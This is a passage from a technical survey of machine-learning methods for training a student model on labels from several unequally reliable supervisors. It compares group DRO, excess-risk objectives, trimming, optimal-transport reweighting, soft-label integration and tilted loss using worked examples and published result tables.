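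The number of supervisors barely affects the number of rounds, but more supervisors require more computation. With a hundred crowd workers, the designer would have to train 101 models instead of one. The procedure also stops when the supervisor with the fewest labels has none left, which wastes everyone else's remaining labels.

To use those labels, Zhang and colleagues multiply each group's excess risk by a factor that grows with the group's number of examples. A supervisor with 10,000 labels gets a factor of 5.5 if the smallest supervisor has 100. When supervisors disagree, this moves the student toward the one with more labels. If worker A in the rating example had 10,000 labels and worker B had 100, the student would end at 0.28 instead of 0.20, and with the numbers reversed it would end at 0.12. Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment does the opposite and favors groups with few labels.

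### One baseline for all supervisors

Training a hundred extra models may take too much compute, so Zhang and colleagues suggest training one reference model and subtracting its loss on each group instead of the group's own floor. They credit this method to Xie and colleagues (2023). Oren and colleagues did something similar in 2019, when they trained a language model for the worst mixture of topics and used a fixed baseline to make the losses on different topics comparable.

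Zhang and colleagues propose using the model with the lowest average loss over all groups as the reference. When the groups are supervisors, this choice defeats the purpose if the reference and the student belong to the same model class. No student can then have a lower average loss than the reference, so any student that doesn't match its loss on every supervisor's labels does worse on at least one supervisor. The best worst-case difference is therefore zero, which the reference itself achieves. With enough labels and full training, the method would return the pooled model.

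A baseline shared by all groups creates a similar problem. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed comparing each group's loss with the loss of a model that always predicts zero. Mo and colleagues show that this pulls the solution toward the baseline, using an example with two groups in which the outcome changes by 1 and by −1 for each unit of the input. The method gives a slope of 0. If both groups' slopes rise by 0.5, to 1.5 and −0.5, the method still gives 0, whereas the excess-risk solution moves to 0.5. A designer who uses a shared baseline should therefore expect it to influence the student much as an additional supervisor would.

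### Adding noise to one group

Mo and colleagues test the excess-risk method in a simulation with 100 groups of 1,000 examples. Each group has its own linear rule, and a setting controls how much noisier the groups with large coefficients are than the others. When all groups are equally noisy, group DRO and the excess-risk method reach the same solution. As the difference in noise grows, the group DRO solution moves toward the noisier groups and the excess-risk solution stays where it was. On 10,000 new groups, the worst excess risk of group DRO rises substantially with the noise difference, while that of the other methods stays about the same.

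Pooled training is one of the methods that hold steady, because its target depends on the average of the groups' rules and not on how noisy their labels are. But when Mo and colleagues change the mix of groups, the pooled solution moves toward whichever kind of group is more common, while the excess-risk solution again does not move. A designer worried only about one noisy supervisor could use pooled training. The excess-risk objective is useful for someone who also wants a supervisor's influence not to depend on how many labels it supplied.

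Mo and colleagues repeated the comparison on records of 41,799 kidney transplant patients at 100 centers, with 210 to 1,255 patients per center. The model predicts how long a transplant will last. On the original data, all the methods did about equally well, with pooled training slightly ahead. The researchers then altered the outcomes at the center the model fitted worst. When they added random noise there, the worst excess risk rose much faster for group DRO than for the other methods. When they instead changed how patients' characteristics related to the outcome, pooled training got considerably worse but the excess-risk method did not.

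The altered relationship represents a real difference between centers, such as better care after surgery, so a good model should learn it. A supervisor with a systematic error would change the data in the same way. The test measures excess risk on each group's own labels, so it would count the student's fit to that error as a success.

Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026) reach the same conclusion about noise in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, which estimates how much a treatment helps different kinds of people, using data from several sites. They find that minimizing the worst loss tends to overfit to noisier populations more than minimizing the worst excess risk does. For squared loss, their solution is a weighted average of the sites' own models, and the weights depend only on those models. With supervisors, a designer could therefore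 combine models that several organizations had each trained on their own labels, without seeing the labels.

### The rating example again

With the floors subtracted, a student that predicts $f$ in the rating example has an excess risk of $(0.4 - f)^2$ on worker A's ratings and $f^2$ on worker B's. These are equal at $f = 0.20$, and the variance of A's ratings no longer has any effect.

Pooled training ends at the same point as excess-risk training when the workers supply equal numbers of ratings, but not when the numbers are unequal. The pooled student would end at 0.36 if A, the biased worker, supplied 90% of the ratings, and at 0.04 if B, the accurate one, did. The excess-risk student ends at 0.20 in both cases, so it does better than the pooled student when most ratings come from A and worse when most come from B.

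Comparing each supervisor with its own loss floor gives up group DRO's guarantee on the loss itself. The excess-risk student's guarantee instead bounds its worst-case gap to the floor, which is at most 0.04 on either worker's ratings. This worst-case gap is a useful diagnostic because it measures only how much the supervisors' regular answers differ. Multiplying it by four gives 0.16, the squared distance between A and B.

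Cross-entropy gives a similar result but not exactly the midpoint. Suppose that one supervisor answers yes to a question with probability $a$ and another with a lower probability $b$. Setting the two excess risks equal gives the student's probability $p$ through

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{H(b) - H(a)}{a - b},$$

where $H$ is the entropy from the previous section. For supervisors who say yes 90% and 60% of the time, the right side is $0.348 / 0.3 = 1.16$, so $p$ is about 0.76. Group DRO would give 0.6 and an equal average 0.75. The result is slightly above the average because cross-entropy rises faster when the student drifts away from the more confident supervisor.

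A supervisor who clicks at random no longer ruins the student. If the other supervisors are right on 95% of questions, the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.75, and all its yes-or-no decisions are right. But 0.75 is far below the 0.95 that the careful supervisors' labels justify, and the student's probability would be the same with one careful supervisor or a hundred. Pooled training on the same number of labels from each of a hundred careful supervisors and one random clicker would give about 0.95.

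With more than two supervisors, only the most extreme ones affect the student. Mo and colleagues prove this for linear models when all groups have the same spread of inputs. The solution is the center of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses every group's best model, so groups strictly inside it have no influence. For ratings, the ellipsoid is an interval, and the student ends halfway between the highest and lowest workers. If nine workers were right on average and a tenth rated comments 2 points too high, the student's ratings would be 1.0 point too high. The error would be 1.02 points under group DRO with the variances from the example, and 0.2 under an equal average.

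### Consistent mistakes have low floors

Subtracting a supervisor's loss floor removes only the random error in its labels. A model can learn to copy a consistent mistake, so the whole mistake remains in the excess risk and counts as something the student has failed to learn.

The table shows the consequences in the example from the previous section, where one of the two supervisors habitually gets the longest fifth of questions wrong. It gives the probability that the student assigns to the correct answer on long questions.

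| Which supervisor has the habit | Pooled, equal numbers | Group DRO | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careless one (20% slips) | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| The careful one (5% slips) | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

When the careless supervisor has the habit, group DRO learns it and the excess-risk student doesn't. The reverse happens when the careful supervisor has the habit. Group DRO puts about 95% of the weight on the careless supervisor, whose answers to long questions are at least right on average. The excess-risk student gives the careful supervisor a little more than half the weight, which is enough for the student to get the long questions wrong.

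In this example, the excess-risk student resembles equal pooling, with a slight preference for the supervisor who makes fewer random errors. This preference helps only if supervisors who make fewer random errors also avoid systematic ones. That may be a reasonable assumption for people who work carefully, but it is doubtful for automated supervisors. A hand-written rule always gives the same answer to the same question, so its loss floor is close to zero even if the rule is wrong. A small language model that always picks its most likely answer has a low floor for the same reason.

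The extreme case is a worker who has swapped the yes and no buttons and otherwise makes mistakes on 10% of questions. Their labels are exactly as predictable as those of a worker who uses the buttons correctly and has the same error rate, so both have the same floor. The excess-risk student ends up predicting 0.5 on every question. A few gold labels would immediately reveal the swap, which even an accurately measured floor can't detect.

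### Estimating a floor from few labels

Designers don't know the floors and have to estimate them. An error that shifts every estimate by the same amount is harmless, because it doesn't change which supervisor has the highest excess risk, but errors that differ between supervisors can change the student's solution. In the rating example, underestimating A's floor by 0.02 while getting B's right would move the student from 0.20 to 0.225. Estimating both floors as zero would return the student to the group DRO solution of 0.30.

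The first problem with supervisors with few labels is that chance can distort their average test loss. If a supervisor flips 20% of labels, the best model's loss is 0.22 on a correct label and 1.61 on a flipped one. An average over 40 test labels could easily be off by 0.17 in either direction, which is more than half the 0.30 gap between this supervisor's loss floor and that of a supervisor who flips 5%. With 1,000 test labels, the error would be about 0.03.

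The other problem is that a model can't learn much from 40 labels. Suppose a pharmacist mislabels 5% of questions, so the true floor is 0.20, and the student's loss on the pharmacist's labels is 0.60. The true excess risk is 0.40, which should give the pharmacist a lot of weight. But if a model trained on only the pharmacist's 40 labels does no better than guessing, its loss is 0.69. The student's estimated excess risk is then −0.09, and the pharmacist loses weight. This error tends to affect the supervisors with the fewest labels, whom group DRO was supposed to protect.

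Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, where hospital patients have had different medical tests. Each combination of tests defines a group. Groups with fewer tests have higher floors even if every diagnosis is correct, because the inputs contain less information. The same would apply to supervisors whose questions give the student different amounts of context.

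Their method estimates each floor by cross-validation. It splits a group's data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, measures its loss on the part left out, and averages the losses after each part has had a turn. An inner round of splitting chooses the type of model, so that the choice doesn't bias the estimate. The method then lowers the estimate by a margin that reflects its uncertainty, because too high a floor would hide a group that still needs training.

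The margin can remove most of the estimated floor. In a heart-disease dataset from four hospitals, the Swiss hospital had 123 patients, and the margin lowered its floor from 0.238 to 0.076. For a hospital in Cleveland with 303 patients, it lowered the floor by half as much. In a version where the hospitals had no tests in common, the Swiss floor fell from 0.237 to 0.027. As the margin brings a hospital's floor close to zero, the method approaches group DRO for that hospital. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, so it has the same effect as the size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues.

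On the hospital data, plain excess-risk training had a worst excess risk of 0.276, compared with 0.197 for group DRO. Konti and colleagues attribute this to unreliable floors. The comparison scores the methods with the same estimated floors, so those scores are unreliable too. On the worst hospital's raw loss, excess-risk training did better, with 0.558 compared with 0.589 for group DRO. Each method did better on the measure the other optimizes, which suggests that there is too little data to tell which is better.

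Their simulations give a clearer result because the true floors are known. In one, three groups of 3,000, 3,000 and 100 patients have no tests in common, and one of the large groups has tests so noisy that its floor is almost as high as the loss from guessing. The worst excess risk was 0.270 with group DRO and 0.124 with excess-risk training. When the smallest group had only 30 patients, the figures were 0.460 and 0.195. But training a separate model for each group did about as well as excess-risk training in both cases, at 0.124 and 0.196. In another simulation, with some shared tests and group sizes from 20,000 down to 30, group DRO and excess-risk training were nearly tied, at 0.672 and 0.653. The smallest group also had the highest loss, so both methods gave it the most weight.

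### Floors measured by large models

The procedure of Mo and colleagues uses the lowest training loss on each supervisor's labels as that supervisor's floor. When large networks memorize the labels, every floor is close to zero, and subtracting the floors barely changes the group DRO objective. The procedure is therefore suited to small models that cannot memorize the labels.

Floors of zero do the most harm when the student is strongly regularized, because its loss then includes the careless supervisor's noise and nothing corrects for it. The designer should therefore measure floors on labels that the supervisor's own model has not trained on, as Konti and colleagues do. The all-at-once algorithm of Zhang and colleagues does this automatically during the first pass, because it uses each label in the comparison before the supervisor's model learns from it. On later passes the estimated floors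 can fall, because the models have already seen the labels.

The size of the models that measure the floors matters even without memorization. Suppose a small model can't distinguish long questions from short ones. Labels from the careful supervisor that habitually gets long questions wrong would then appear to be wrong at random 23% of the time, and its measured floor would be 0.54 instead of 0.20. Using that floor with the careless supervisor's 0.50 would leave the careful supervisor with almost no weight, and the student would give the correct answer to long questions a probability of about 0.8.

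A floor from a weak model therefore treats any pattern that the model can't learn as noise. Here the pattern was a mistake, so ignoring it helped. If the pharmacist were the careful supervisor instead, and the unusual answers to long questions were correct, using this floor would discard the pharmacist's knowledge.

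## Restricting or redirecting the worst-case weights

Several methods change the weighting itself, so they don't need loss floors. Some raise a group's weight based on something other than high loss, some limit which examples can get extra weight, and others don't use the supervisors as groups.

### Favoring the group whose labels help the others

Common Gradient Descent beat group DRO when Piratla and colleagues flipped 20% of one group's labels. At each step, it gives more weight to the group where training would most reduce the loss averaged over all groups.

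Let $g_k$ be the gradient of group $k$'s average loss. A small training step on group $k$ changes group $j$'s loss by about $-\eta_\theta\, g_j \cdot g_k$, so the step helps group $j$ when the two gradients point in similar directions. Adding up this effect over all groups gives the weight update

$$q_k \leftarrow q_k \exp\Big(\eta_q\; g_k \cdot \sum_j g_j\Big),$$

after which the algorithm divides all the weights by their sum.

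Random errors raise a group's loss, but they don't raise its average gradient in the same way. In the earlier example, the careless supervisor flips 20% of labels, the careful one flips 5%, and the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8. If the student's only parameter is its log-odds for the correct answer, a group's average gradient is the student's probability minus the share of correct labels. That is 0 for the careless supervisor and −0.15 for the careful one. The exponents in the weight update, before the step size, are 0 and 0.0225, so weight moves to the careful supervisor, whereas group DRO moved it to the careless one.

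For smooth, bounded losses, Piratla and colleagues prove that the method approaches a point where the gradient of the equally weighted average of the group losses is zero. If the losses are also convex, that point is the student that pooled training would produce from equal numbers of labels per supervisor. In the rating example, this student would predict 0.20 however noisy worker A is.

The method therefore has the same weakness as a majority vote when most supervisors share a mistake. Suppose nine of ten supervisors get a tricky question wrong, the pharmacist gets it right, and all ten make errors on 5% of labels. The pharmacist's gradient opposes the other nine, so the pharmacist loses weight while the student learns the majority's answer. The student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.5 under group DRO.

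In practice, Piratla and colleagues used a modified update, because the size of the gradients varies so widely that the weights become unstable. They kept only the angle between gradients and scaled it by the losses, which makes the exponent

$$\eta_q \sum_j \sqrt{L_k L_j}\, \cos(g_k, g_j).$$

This makes the update depend on the losses again. With exactly two supervisors, the exponents are proportional to $L_1 + c$ and $L_2 + c$, where $c = \sqrt{L_1 L_2}\cos(g_1, g_2)$. The shared $c$ cancels when the weights are normalized, so the method updates the weights exactly as group DRO does.

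With one careless and two careful supervisors, the careless one gains weight until the student's probability for the correct answer passes 0.8. After that, its gradient opposes the other two gradients and its weight falls. The modified update therefore needs at least three supervisors, most of them reliable.

On real data, Piratla and colleagues used groups of inputs, not supervisors. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

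| Dataset | Pooled training | Group DRO | Common Gradient Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 0.0 | 48.5 | 65.6 |
| Waterbirds | 61.2 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
| Celebrity faces | 45.2 | 86.1 | 90.0 |
| Sentence pairs | 69.0 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| Toxic comments | 56.0 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| Land use | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.0 |

Common Gradient Descent beats both group DRO and pooled training on the first three datasets and does about as well as the better of the two on the last three. On tumor images and on wealth estimates for new countries, where group DRO trails pooled training, its performance falls between theirs. This consistency helps when it is unclear whether a group's high loss comes from noise or from the model neglecting that group. The results are weaker evidence for a crowd of supervisors, because none of these groups had a shared mistake that the test labels would have exposed.

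### Discarding the highest losses

Some forms of worst-case training don't need groups and instead train on the examples with the highest losses, regardless of who labeled them. A common version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimizes the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. Mislabeled examples tend to have high losses, so these methods tend to select them.

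In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained models on records used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Worst-case training was less accurate than pooled training, and its accuracy fluctuated between passes over the data. Removing the 1,000 worst-fitted of the 5,049 training examples made it accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels then brought back both problems but hardly affected pooled training.

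Their method, whose name stands for distributional and outlier robust optimization, discards a share $\epsilon$ of each batch before looking for the worst case:

1. Compute the student's loss on every example in the batch and sort the losses.
2. Discard the share $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Train on the worst-fitted share $\alpha$ of the rest.

With a batch of 200, $\epsilon$ at 1% and $\alpha$ at 10%, the student would ignore the two examples with the highest losses and train on the next 20. It can still train on the ignored examples in a later batch if their losses fall.

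Zhai and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of several overlapping groups, such as men, women or people of a given race. The results, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Pooled training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Celebrity faces | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| Toxic comments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

The confidence intervals of the last two columns overlap for toxic comments but not for the other two datasets. On the faces, trimming also reduced the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between passes from 21.5 points to 16.8. With $\alpha$ fixed at 20%, the best share to discard there was 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues suspect is close to the real share of bad labels. Raising the share further eventually lowered accuracy.

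They suggest that the same idea could work for group DRO but leave the design to future work. The obvious design, which discards the same share of each supervisor's labels before comparing the losses, can fail even in the simple example with 20% and 5% flips, where the losses differ by 0.208. Discarding the 5% of labels with the highest loss in each group removes all the careful supervisor's wrong labels but only a quarter of the careless one's, and the difference grows slightly, to 0.219. Closing it would require discarding 20% from both, and three quarters of the labels discarded from the careful supervisor would be correct.

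Discarding the 12.5% of labels with the highest loss, pooled across both supervisors, would remove exactly the incorrect ones if the student were equally sure of every answer. A real student is surer of some answers than others, so the highest losses will include correct labels on questions where it is confidently wrong. This trimming would discard the pharmacist's answers to tricky questions first. A negative tilt, which lowers the weight of high-loss supervisors instead of discarding single labels, carries a similar risk.

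The theory behind the method is also fairly weak for small groups. Zhai and colleagues bound the worst group's loss by the larger of two quantities, one of which is

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group and $\sigma$ limits the root-mean-square loss on clean data. For a pharmacist with 2% of the labels and 1% discarded, this is about $15\sigma$, too high to rule out a useless student. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the training algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from data with some corrupted points.

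### Allowing only simple groups

A group of mislabeled examples usually has nothing in common except the wrong labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) uses this to separate them from neglected groups, which tend to share a visible feature such as a land background. A second, smaller model called the adversary sets each example's weight. It is trained to give high weights to examples with high losses, but a penalty on its complexity restricts it to weightings with a short description.

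The adversary gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on the example's label and the features from the student's last layer. It never receives the group labels. One version of the penalty limits how much information passes through the adversary, and another limits the size of its parameters. The student trains on the weighted examples, the adversary adjusts the weights to the new losses, and the two steps repeat.

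The worst-group accuracies, in percent, show how much the restriction recovers without group labels on the training data. The last column gives results for group DRO, which uses those labels.

| Dataset | Pooled training | CVaR | Bitrate-constrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.0 | 75.5 | 86.3 | 91.1 |
| Celebrity faces | 46.9 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| Toxic comments | 57.2 | 60.2 | 68.7 | 70.0 |

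In another test, with random label errors added to the training sets of birds and faces, the restricted method outperformed CVaR and a method that retrains on the first model's mistakes.

This protection mostly disappears when the groups are supervisors. Among 100 supervisors, "labeled by supervisor 7" takes only about seven bits to write down, while listing which 20 of that supervisor's 100 labels are wrong would take about 69 bits. A restricted adversary with access to supervisor identities can't pick out the wrong labels, but it can easily put extra weight on everything supervisor 7 labeled, including the correct labels. Group DRO over supervisors is itself a worst case over short descriptions, each naming one supervisor.

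A designer could let the adversary's weights depend on the question but not on who labeled it. If the pipeline assigns questions at random, the adversary can't single out the careless supervisor's labels, so no supervisor gets extra weight. The method then protects neglected kinds of question instead of neglected supervisors. If the pharmacist labels only drug questions, "questions about drugs" is a simple group that can still gain weight, and so can the kinds of question that a careless specialist labels.

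Hiding the identity may not be enough either, because the adversary sees the label next to the student's features. A fairly simple rule could pick out a picture labeled "waterbird" whose features look like a landbird's. The paper acknowledges that if the adversary can separate the mislabeled examples despite the restriction, the student will memorize them. The restriction apparently prevented this in the paper's tests, but a designer would have to check for each new dataset.

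### Weighting labels by their distance from trusted examples

An October 2026 method drops the loss as a signal. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compare each training example with a small set of trusted ones. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one collection of points onto another. Their method works as follows:

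1. Take a validation set with correct labels and known groups, and build a reference set from it that consists mainly of the small groups.
2. Within each label, find the cheapest way to move the training examples onto the reference examples. The cost of a move is the squared distance between the features that a pretrained network computes for the two examples.
3. For each training example $i$, compute the potential $f_i$, a number that indicates how much the total cost would rise if the example counted for more.
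4. Set the example's weight in proportion to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ, and train the student once on the weighted examples.

An example near the trusted ones has a low potential and gets a high weight. A landbird over land mislabeled "waterbird" would be compared with waterbirds over land. The backgrounds match, but the birds don't, and Jo and colleagues found that such examples get low weights. The weights also vary a lot within a group. Half of the waterbirds over land had weights between 0.9 and 16 times the average.

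The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, when a share of all training labels is randomly flipped. The neighbor method, an earlier technique for the same problem, corrects labels by comparing each example with similar ones.

| Dataset | Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds | Neighbor method | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
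| Waterbirds | Optimal transport | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| Celebrity faces | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Celebrity faces | Neighbor method | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| Celebrity faces | Optimal transport | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

In another test, closer to the case of unequal supervisors, Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the smallest groups, at rates up to 60%. On Waterbirds, these were the two groups with an unusual background, which make up about 5% of the images, so even at the highest rate only about 3% of all labels were wrong. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 60%, the neighbor method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, probably because most of a bird's neighbors now had wrong labels too. Optimal transport still reached 78.3% at the 60% rate. On the faces at that rate, optimal transport reached 84.8% and the neighbor method 63.7%.

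This is good evidence that a method can cope when most labels in one part of the data are wrong, as might happen if one bad specialist labeled that part. But the test favors the method, because a waterbird over land that is mislabeled "landbird" is compared with landbirds over water, which differ from it in both bird and background.

Applied to supervisors, the method would weight each label separately, so the pharmacist would benefit if the trusted examples included tricky drug questions. A careless generalist would lose influence only on the labels that look wrong. This works only if the pretrained features separate questions with different answers. Two drug questions that differ in a single name can have opposite answers and nearly identical features, whereas photographs of different birds probably have quite different features. The method also can't help with kinds of question missing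 from the trusted set. Jo and colleagues call missing groups an open problem.

### Combining the labels before looking for the worst group

If several supervisors label the same inputs, a designer can merge their labels for each input into one and define the worst-case groups by type of input instead of by supervisor. A careless supervisor then can't gain weight just by being careless. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for toxic content in chatbot conversations, where each text had labels from three people and three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2).

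A small network reads the text and gives each supervisor a weight, and the weighted average of their labels is the text's soft label. The classifier trains on these soft labels. To learn the weights, the method uses 1,000 gold-labeled examples, grouped by topic and correct label. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute soft labels for a batch with the current supervisor weights.
2. Take a trial step that trains the classifier on them.
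3. Measure the trial classifier's worst-group loss on gold examples, and adjust the weighting network to reduce it.
4. Recompute the soft labels and take the real training step.

The method therefore takes the worst case only over groups of gold-labeled examples. A supervisor's labels gain influence when they help the classifier on its worst group, rather than when the classifier fits them badly. Since the weights depend on the text, the method could learn to give more weight to the pharmacist's labels on drug questions and to other supervisors' labels elsewhere.

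There were two tasks. One sorts questions into 15 categories and has 6,941 training examples. The other judges whether a response is toxic and has 28,194. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training labels and method | Questions, average | Questions, worst group | Responses, average | Responses, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, pooled training | 73.8 | 66.6 | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Majority vote, group DRO | 74.9 | 68.2 | 79.8 | 62.3 |
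| Gold labels only, group DRO | 65.3 | 54.1 | 85.0 | 67.1 |
| Learned soft labels | 78.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 | 77.8 |

On responses, group DRO with the 1,000 gold examples did better than majority votes on the full training set. Better labels mattered more than the worst-case objective, which raised the majority vote's worst-group score by less than three points. On questions, the gold set was too small for 15 categories, and the supervisors' labels were much more useful. The learned weights beat the majority vote with group DRO by only 1.3 points on the worst group of questions. The 1,000 gold examples were spread over many combinations of topic and category, so some groups probably had very few.

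Cheng and colleagues also tested Snorkel, which infers the correct labels from how often supervisors agree, as the Dawid-Skene method does. It reached only 47.5% on the worst group of questions. They note that such methods can perform poorly when supervisors aren't independent, and two of their language models were GPT-4 and a variant of it.

The paper's own method roughly doubles the computation needed for training. It also assumes that at least one supervisor gave the correct label for each text, since no weighting of wrong labels can produce the right answer.

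Cleaning the labels without gold examples is also possible. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels over Imbalanced Subpopulations*, count how many of an example's nearest neighbors, according to the student's own features, have the same label. From this count they estimate a confidence $w$ between 0 and 1 that the label is correct, and replace the label with

$$w \times \text{given label} + (1 - w) \times \text{student's prediction}.$$

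The student then trains on the worst-fitted part of each batch, as in CVaR, but with the corrected labels. Chen and colleagues avoid using the loss to find wrong labels because small groups also tend to have high losses. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, their method recognized wrong labels in the small groups better than a leading method that treats low-loss labels as correct, and it classified those groups more accurately.

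This approach suits scattered mistakes by one supervisor, since most neighbors will have correct labels from that supervisor or others, but it doesn't suit systematic errors, because a specialist who mislabels a whole kind of question creates neighbors that agree with each other. The other neighbor method collapsed in Jo and colleagues' test, which suggests this one could fail too, although the two differ in their details. Conversely, if generalists answer most of the neighboring drug questions wrongly, the pharmacist's correct labels get low confidence, and the student's prediction, which follows the generalists, largely replaces them.

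### Taking the worst case over the true label

A worst case can also cover what the correct answer might be, instead of which supervisor to satisfy. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* starts from an estimate of how often each supervisor confuses one answer with another. As in the Dawid-Skene method, Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible answer. The error rates may be wrong, so the method trains for the worst probabilities within a distance $\epsilon$ of the estimated ones:

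$$\min_\theta \; \overline{\max_{Q:\; d(Q, P) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\, \ell(\theta; x, y)},$$

where the bar is an average over inputs, $P$ contains the estimated probabilities for the correct answer to $x$, and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of probabilities.

Suppose the careful supervisor, with a 5% error rate, answers yes to a question, and the careless one, with a 20% error rate, answers no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds for yes are $(0.95 \times 0.20)/(0.05 \times 0.80) = 4.75$ to 1, or a probability of 0.83. If $\epsilon$ lets the probability move by 0.1 either way, it can lie between 0.73 and 0.93. By the maximum-entropy argument for cross-entropy, the student with the lowest worst-case loss predicts the most uncertain of these values, 0.73. If the estimate had been 0.55, the range would have included 0.5 and the student would have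 learned nothing from that question. The paper's algorithm has a similar effect, because it labels an example only when one answer is clearly more likely and leaves out the rest.

Unlike in group DRO, a worker who clicks at random does no harm here, because their label is equally likely under either answer and so does not change the posterior. More generally, a supervisor's random errors reduce its influence instead of increasing it.

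The method relies on the estimated error rates being roughly right. In the earlier case where supervisors A and B share a habit, both have an estimated error rate of 0%, so where they err together, the wrong answer gets a probability near 1. Moving that probability by 0.1 leaves the student about 90% sure of the wrong answer. A radius large enough to include the truth would make the student undecided on nearly every question, including the four fifths that A and B answer correctly. The paper's practical version limits only the average distance over all examples, so the worst case can include a larger change on some questions and none on others. But the larger changes fall wherever they raise the loss most, which need not be where A and B are wrong.

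### Where gold labels are needed

Optimal transport and the learned soft labels use gold labels during training, and both need the group of each gold example. The other methods can train without gold labels. Common Gradient Descent needs the group of every training example, as group DRO does. Taking the worst case over the true label requires estimated error rates, which can come from the supervisors' overlapping labels.

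The experiments with Common Gradient Descent, trimming and the bitrate restriction all used a validation set with group labels and no deliberately added errors to choose models. Zhai and colleagues tried several ways to choose a model without group labels and found none satisfactory. A designer who has only the supervisors' labels should therefore expect lower accuracy than these tables report. One who can obtain about a thousand gold labels could first train a student on those alone, as Cheng and colleagues did. If that student beats one trained on the supervisors' labels, improving the labels matters more than adjusting the weights.

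## Giving less weight to supervisors the student fits worst

A designer who expects careless supervisors can do the opposite of group DRO and lower the weight of any supervisor whose labels the student fits badly. Researchers have tested at least two such methods on weak-to-strong training.

### One formula for both rules

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss with an exponential average that can favor either high or low losses. With one group per supervisor, the tilted loss is

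$$J_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{t} \ln\left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, e^{\,t L_k(\theta)} \right),$$

where the number $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches 0, $J_t$ approaches the average loss over all labels, which is pooled training. When $t$ is large and positive, the highest loss dominates the sum and $J_t$ approaches $\max_k L_k$, the group DRO objective. When $t$ is large and negative, the lowest loss dominates, and the student trains mainly on the supervisor it already fits best.

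A training step on $J_t$ adds up the groups' gradients with the weights

$$q_k = \frac{n_k\, e^{\,t L_k}}{\sum_j n_j\, e^{\,t L_j}}.$$

In the earlier example, one supervisor flips 20% of labels and has a loss of 0.500, and the other flips 5% and has a loss of 0.292. If both supply the same number of labels, the careless one's weight depends on the tilt as follows:

| Tilt | 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −10 |
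|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless supervisor's weight | 89% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 11% |

Group DRO also reached 89% in this example, after 1,000 updates of each weight at a step size of 0.01. The match is exact because $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$. With the student held fixed, group DRO is therefore equivalent to a tilt that rises steadily during training. A tilted loss keeps $t$ constant and uses only the current losses, so a supervisor with a high loss early in training regains its weight as soon as that loss falls.

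A moderate positive tilt can help when groups differ in their data but not in label quality. Li and colleagues tried $t = 0.1$ on vehicle recordings from 23 sensors, with one group per sensor. Accuracy on the worst tenth of sensors rose from 42.1% to 70.7%, and average accuracy stayed at 85.3%. They warn that a badly chosen tilt could magnify the influence of biased or corrupted data.

Negative tilts can make optimization harder, because the tilted loss can have several local minima even if every group's loss is convex. Take two workers who are equally noisy and whose average ratings differ by $D$. For a student halfway between them, the curvature of the tilted loss is $2 + tD^2$, which becomes negative once $t$ is below $-2/D^2$. The halfway point is then no longer a minimum, and the student ends up near one of the workers. The starting point can determine which one. With $D = 0.4$, as in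 the rating example, this happens below $t = -12.5$. Li and colleagues handle this by starting at $t = 0$ and lowering the tilt gradually, so that the solution moves continuously away from the pooled one.

The right size of $t$ also depends on the scale of the losses. In the rating example, where worker A is biased and noisier, a tilt of −2 moves the student only from the pooled 0.20 to 0.18, but a tilt of −20 moves it to 0.003, making the student almost a copy of worker B.

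### A hundred annotators, eighty of them guessing

The most direct test of a negative tilt over supervisors uses CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators, of whom 20 always gave the correct label and 80 picked a class at random. With $t = -2$, test accuracy was 82.5%, the same as for a model trained only on the reliable annotators' labels. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar had reported 77.7% in the same setup with an earlier method that trains in two passes.

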